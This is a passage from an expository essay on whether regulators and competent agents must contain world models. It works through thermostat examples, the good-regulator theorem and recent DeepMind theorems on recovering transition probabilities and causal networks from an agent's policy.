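|---|---|---|
| 0 | no temperature is possible | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the smallest set, the beliefs are exact and change as they did in the POMDP interpretation. The update is {2} from a stored reading of 1, which equals ψ(2), and {1} from a stored reading of 2, which equals ψ(1). Every other reading is impossible under these beliefs, so its update is empty and satisfies the condition automatically. The same is true of every update from a stored reading of 0, where the belief is already empty.

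The largest set gives vaguer beliefs. When the reading is 0 or 1, the heater is on and the temperature could be 1 or 2. Both lead to 2, so the update is {2}, as ψ(2) requires. When the reading is 2, the next reading is 1 and the update is {1}, but ψ(1) is {1, 2}. This is still consistent, because the thermostat counts as having forgotten something it could have deduced.

A set that fails also illustrates the lemma. If we add (2, 1) to the largest set, a reading of 2 means the temperature is 1 or 2. With the heater off, the next reading could then be 0, which makes the update {0}. But ψ(0) is {1, 2}, so the beliefs are inconsistent. The system also leaves this set, since (2, 1) leads to (0, 0).

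The thermostat has eight regulating sets, because an observer can add any combination of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) to the smallest one. None of them gives the most natural interpretation, in which each reading means certainty about that temperature. That interpretation comes from {(0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2)}. The system never leaves this set, so the beliefs are consistent, but the set includes a room at 0, so it isn't a regulating set. Under the largest regulating set, a reading of 0 means the belief that the room is at 1 or 2. This strange belief arises only because the set includes starting pairs in which the stored reading is out of date.

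### A device with one state

The theorem also applies to a device that does nothing. Suppose a room's temperature alternates between 1 and 2 on its own, and a brick sits on the windowsill. The brick has one state, *, one action and one possible observation. The good set contains both temperatures, and the regulating set {(*, 1), (*, 2)} pairs the brick's state with each of them. The brick is therefore a good regulator that "believes" the temperature is 1 or 2. This belief stays the same after each update because the two temperatures swap.

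Virgo and colleagues make the same point with a doorstop. They call the interpretation that gives it a belief trivial, because the belief never depends on anything that happens to the doorstop. They contrast this with a detective who questions witnesses, eliminates suspects and changes beliefs in response to the evidence. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers should always start by building a model.

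The brick can't have exact beliefs about this room. If ψ(*) were {1}, the update after one step would be {2}, which isn't a subset of {1}. The thermostat's exact beliefs therefore depend on its having different states for different temperatures.

Exact beliefs are not enough to make a model interesting, though. Suppose the brick is replaced with a clock that ticks between states p and q, starting at p when the room is at 1. The pairs (p, 1) and (q, 2) form a regulating set, so the clock's state identifies the exact temperature at every step. But like the clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton, it has no connection to the room. If someone delays the room by one step, the clock will be wrong from then on, whereas the thermostat will store the new temperature at the next reading.

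### How much "having a model" means

In this sense, having a model of the environment is the same as being able to regulate it, so having a model can't explain why a regulator succeeds. The definition of success is also very lenient, because it requires only one suitable starting pair. With the cooler wired in place of the heater, switching "off" warms the room, so a room at 2 with a stored reading of 2 stays there. This makes {(2, 2)} a regulating set, and the miswired thermostat still counts as a good regulator with a correct belief, although it drives the room to 0 from any stored reading of 0 or 1.

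Virgo and colleagues draw an informal corollary that every system that successfully regulates itself has a model of its environment. A pebble that stays intact on a calm beach satisfies this, so the corollary isn't specific to living things. Self-regulation would be more informative if the system's belief about its environment also had to depend on what it observes. Virgo and colleagues expect that there is more to discover about how closely an agent and its environment are "intertwined", but they don't yet have a measure of it.

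They also accept that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which regulating set describes how it achieves that goal. They suggest that a theory could study every combination of these choices at once, score the combinations numerically, or take the good set to be all the states in which the system still exists. The last suggestion would bring their theorem close to Barandiaran and colleagues' account of norms, but the observer would still choose the regulating set, and so the agent's beliefs.

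The simple thermostat has a model by this definition, even though it lacks the planning thermostat's copy of the room's rule. In the original room, the theorem gives the same result for both devices because they have the same regulating sets and beliefs. The copy makes a difference only in the room with the cooler. There, the simple thermostat's largest regulating set contains two pairs, (2, 1) and (2, 2), while the planning thermostat's contains all six pairs in the good set once someone has corrected its copy.

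## Recovering world models from competent behaviour

The planning thermostat's copy of the room's rule matters only when something changes, such as the wiring or the temperature the owner wants. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that if a system does well through many such changes, an observer who tests it thoroughly enough can work out how its environment behaves. Their 2024 theorem covers changes to the environment, and their 2025 theorem covers changes of goal.

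### Adapting to new environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) represents the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside. Seeding clouds changes the chance of rain, but pushing a barometer's needle to "rain" does not, even though the needle and the rain normally go together.

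Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision after being told which intervention has taken place. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best decision. They prove that if regret stays low for a very large set of interventions, including random mixtures of them, the agent's decisions determine the causal network for every variable that affects its utility. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances. An observer can reconstruct the network exactly from optimal decisions. When the decisions are slightly worse, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

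The proof uses the points at which a decision changes. Suppose someone should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.5, and the natural chance of rain is 0.8. An experimenter with a weather machine leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces it to be sunny, so the chance of rain is 0.8q. A person who knows this starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees only that the decision changes at this value of q can calculate that the natural chance of rain is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer can find out how rain depends on clouds by repeating the procedure with clouds forced to be present and then absent.

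Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect each other. Conversely, an accurate causal network is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over its variables.

The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the variables that matter for utility, so it applies to the person with the umbrella but not to a thermostat. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title indicates such an extension.

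### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent sees the environment's state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a). There are finitely many states and at least two actions, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The thermostat's three-temperature room meets these conditions. A world model is an estimate of P_ss′(a) with bounded error.

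The simplest goals are to reach any one of a given set of state-action pairs, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out five repair operations with the right result each time, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. This goal has depth 5.

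The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success with the best policy).

If δ = 0.2 and the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, for instance, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it. They prove that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with error

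|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.014 at depth 2,001. Even for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal one, the error is at most 0.046 at depth 2,001. Rare events are harder to estimate. If P = 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 2,001 is also about 0.001, so it can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand outcome from an impossible one.

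Richens and colleagues compare this with two more familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. This avoids the earlier ambiguity about whether the thermostat wants warmth and has true beliefs or wants cold and has false ones, because the observer sets the goals and the agent has to achieve them in the real environment.

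### Ten tries at one event

Suppose that action a in state s leads to s′ with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to discover this number. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action a now, and then have at most k successes in ten tries;
- take action b now, and then have more than k successes in ten tries.

In each try, the agent returns to s and takes action a, and the try succeeds if the next state is s′. The agent can always get back to s eventually, so the only thing outside its control is how many tries succeed. Its first action commits it to one alternative.

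| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

An optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 7, so the observer can infer that the probability is roughly 0.7. The exact estimate is (7 − 1/2)/10 = 0.65, and any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch. With 100 tries, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because the first action is one subgoal and each try adds two.

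An imperfect agent's switching point can differ only slightly from a perfect agent's. If δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative only when the better one is no more than twice as likely to succeed. This allows mistakes at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the switch comes at 6, 7 or 8 and the estimate is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats the questions for every combination of s, a and s′.

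### The experiments

Richens and colleagues used a simpler version with weaker guarantees in their experiments, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With P = 0.7, ten successes in a row have probability 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. The agent therefore prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures. The observer places the switch at 2.5 failures and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives an estimate for P of about 0.72.

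The test environment had 20 states and five actions. Its transition probabilities were random, and each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
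|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals eventually stop reducing the error, and what remains seems to come mostly from the agent's own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, the agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an outcome has probability 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last column.

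Every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from those with low average regret. This suggests that the strict regret bound is stronger than necessary.

However, the researchers had built every agent with an explicit world model, which it used for planning. The extraction algorithm used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

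### Agents that need to know less

Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an optimal agent that cares only about the next step puts no limits on any transition probability. Suppose such an agent chooses "on" when asked to make the next temperature 2. Then "on" is at least as likely as "off" to lead to 2, but the two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, both 0.5, or both zero. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of each probability.

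Comparisons between actions still give information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function, without requiring it to do well at many different goals. They find the composite goals of the 2025 theorem unnatural. If all environments with n states and m actions are equally likely at first, and the reward isn't the same in every state, the optimal policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

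With three states and two actions, as in the thermostat's room, this is 3 bits. Each of the eight possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out seven-eighths of the environments. A full world model would specify 12 independent probabilities, so 3 bits is a very partial description. The result concerns only the amount of information, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form it takes inside the agent.

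Pursuing many goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. Suppose a room's state includes its temperature and the position of a dial, which change together at each step. The transition probabilities are the same whether the temperature moves the dial or the dial sets the temperature, so an agent can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing which causes the other. The agent does need to know the direction of causation if someone might hold the dial still.

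The theorem does not cover systems that learn as they go, such as the program that tests a button to find out whether it raises or lowers a number. If the program had to commit to one of two alternatives with its first press, it could only guess. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn during the task in environments too complicated to model beforehand.

### Average performance and hidden states

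The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that meets the regret bound for every goal and sees the environment's whole state. Nayebi drops all three assumptions and treats each goal as a bet. If the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, the other wins with probability 1/2 − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

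w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

At k = 6 in the ten-try example, the better alternative wins with probability 0.65, so m = 0.15. An agent that picks the worse alternative a fifth of the time wins with probability 0.59, a regret of about 9%. Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely picks the worse alternative unless the two are nearly equal. An observer can then estimate a transition probability from how often the agent chooses "more than k" at each value of k.

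This doesn't work when part of the state is hidden, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi instead looks for the agent's predictive state, meaning the probabilities of future observations after each possible sequence of actions, given the history so far. Bets on whether an event will happen aren't enough to recover these probabilities. An optimal agent bets "yes" on an event whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which all the best bets are the same but some of the probabilities differ.

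We can estimate an event's probability by offering the agent choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the event has probability 0.7, an optimal agent prefers betting on it to entering any of the first seven lotteries, which gives an estimate of 7/10. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

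Nayebi also derives a result about memory. Suppose the absent-minded driver has to bet, at each of the two identical exits, on whether turning off there leads home. The chance that it does is 0.1 at the first exit and 0.9 at the second. A driver whose memory is in the same state at both exits has to bet the same way at both, so the average regret is at least 0.44. A driver who does better must have a memory that distinguishes the exits. That memory can take any form, however, including a look-up table that stores the entire history.

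Further assumptions give stronger conclusions. If the right bet depends on a hidden condition, such as whether the season is wet or dry, the agent's memory must track that condition. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions but makes no claim about feelings. The comparison goes well beyond the theorem, since a single stored bit can distinguish two seasons. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and store no unnecessary distinctions, their memories match except for the labels of the states.

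None of this recovers counterfactuals, meaning facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. If "on" and "off" each warm a room on half of all days, the transition probabilities are the same whether the two actions work on the same days or on opposite days.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. They argue that the environment's transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's policy. The agent's internal workings determine that policy, so they must also contain enough information to work out the probabilities. Richens and colleagues contrast their conclusion with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations.

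This reasoning is valid, but it also applies to a look-up table. Suppose someone works out the best first action in the ten-try example for each k from 0 to 10 and stores the answers in a table. The table has seven b's followed by four a's. The extraction algorithm finds the switch and returns 0.65, as it would for a planner. But no entry in the table is an estimate of the probability, and the table never predicts anything. The observer produces the estimate from the position of the switch and knowledge of what each row's goal means.

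"The system contains a world model" can therefore mean that an observer could compute one from the system's responses, or that the system consults one when it acts. Only the first follows from the theorems. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning. Their conclusion about training is right if learning a model means acquiring the information in it. It doesn't follow that engineers have to build a separate model, or that training will produce one.

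To find out whether a system uses a model, an experimenter can alter the model and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and when they changed it, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, but a representation of the current position is not a model of what actions do.

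Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to show that an agent has a world model risks circularity, because it requires assuming that the agent will respond sensibly to the change. The warning is fair when the response is only assumed, but circularity seems less of a problem when an experiment measures the response. The Othello network, for example, could have ignored the altered board.

### Could the system be a table?

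Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, reply to the look-up table example by arguing that no realistic agent could work that way. They define an agent as a system that builds a world model, uses it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably takes the best one. In their example of someone choosing whether to walk to campus or take the bus, a table would need a row for every combination of weather, delays, timing and goals. For an unlisted situation, it could only interpolate from similar ones, which fails if, say, rain and a late bus interact unexpectedly. They conclude that a system that succeeds across many circumstances must contain something that predicts the outcome of each action.

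No physical table could hold a row for every goal. The environment in the experiments has 100 combinations of state and action, and a goal can be any set of them, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets even for goals of depth 1. But the proof of the 2025 theorem needs only a small selection of goals. With ten tries, 11 values of k and 2,000 combinations of s, a and s′, a table of the first actions needs only 22,000 rows. An agent could therefore use a stored table to be competent at the goals that reveal the model, but not at every goal in the class.

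Some systems that aren't tables don't predict either. A device could store the number 7 and follow the rule "choose b if k is less than 7, otherwise a". This is much more compact than a table when there are many tries. A different transition probability would require a different number, so the number represents something about the environment, and it seems reasonable to call it a very small world model. But the device only compares k with this number and never works out what either action would lead to, so it isn't an agent by Adlam and colleagues' definition, even though it answers these questions perfectly.

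Adlam and colleagues concede that, outside quantum physics, the difference between a system that models its environment and one that simply maps inputs to outputs is a matter of degree, since the former also relies on similarities to earlier cases. This weakens the inference from competence to deliberation, because a system could do much more than look up answers in a table and still do little explicit comparison of alternatives.

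### What remains unproved about search and goals

The theorems limit how badly a system can perform, but not how much memory it has or how long its designers spent preparing it. A designer could therefore do all the searching in advance and give the system only the resulting rules. For a large enough class of goals, searching a world model when a new goal arrives may be the only practical method. Proving this would require limits on the system's size and computing time, which Richens and colleagues do not impose. Their test agents planned only because the researchers had designed them to.

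The theorems also don't show that a competent system represents a goal of its own. In the 2025 theorem, the observer supplies a goal with each question. The agent has to respond differently to different goals, so it must process them in some way, but it doesn't have to keep any of them after the task or prefer one to another. Nayebi's agents likewise receive each bet from outside. Richens and Everitt use a single fixed utility function, but their observer has to know it before reconstructing the causal network, and the proof doesn't require the agent to store it.
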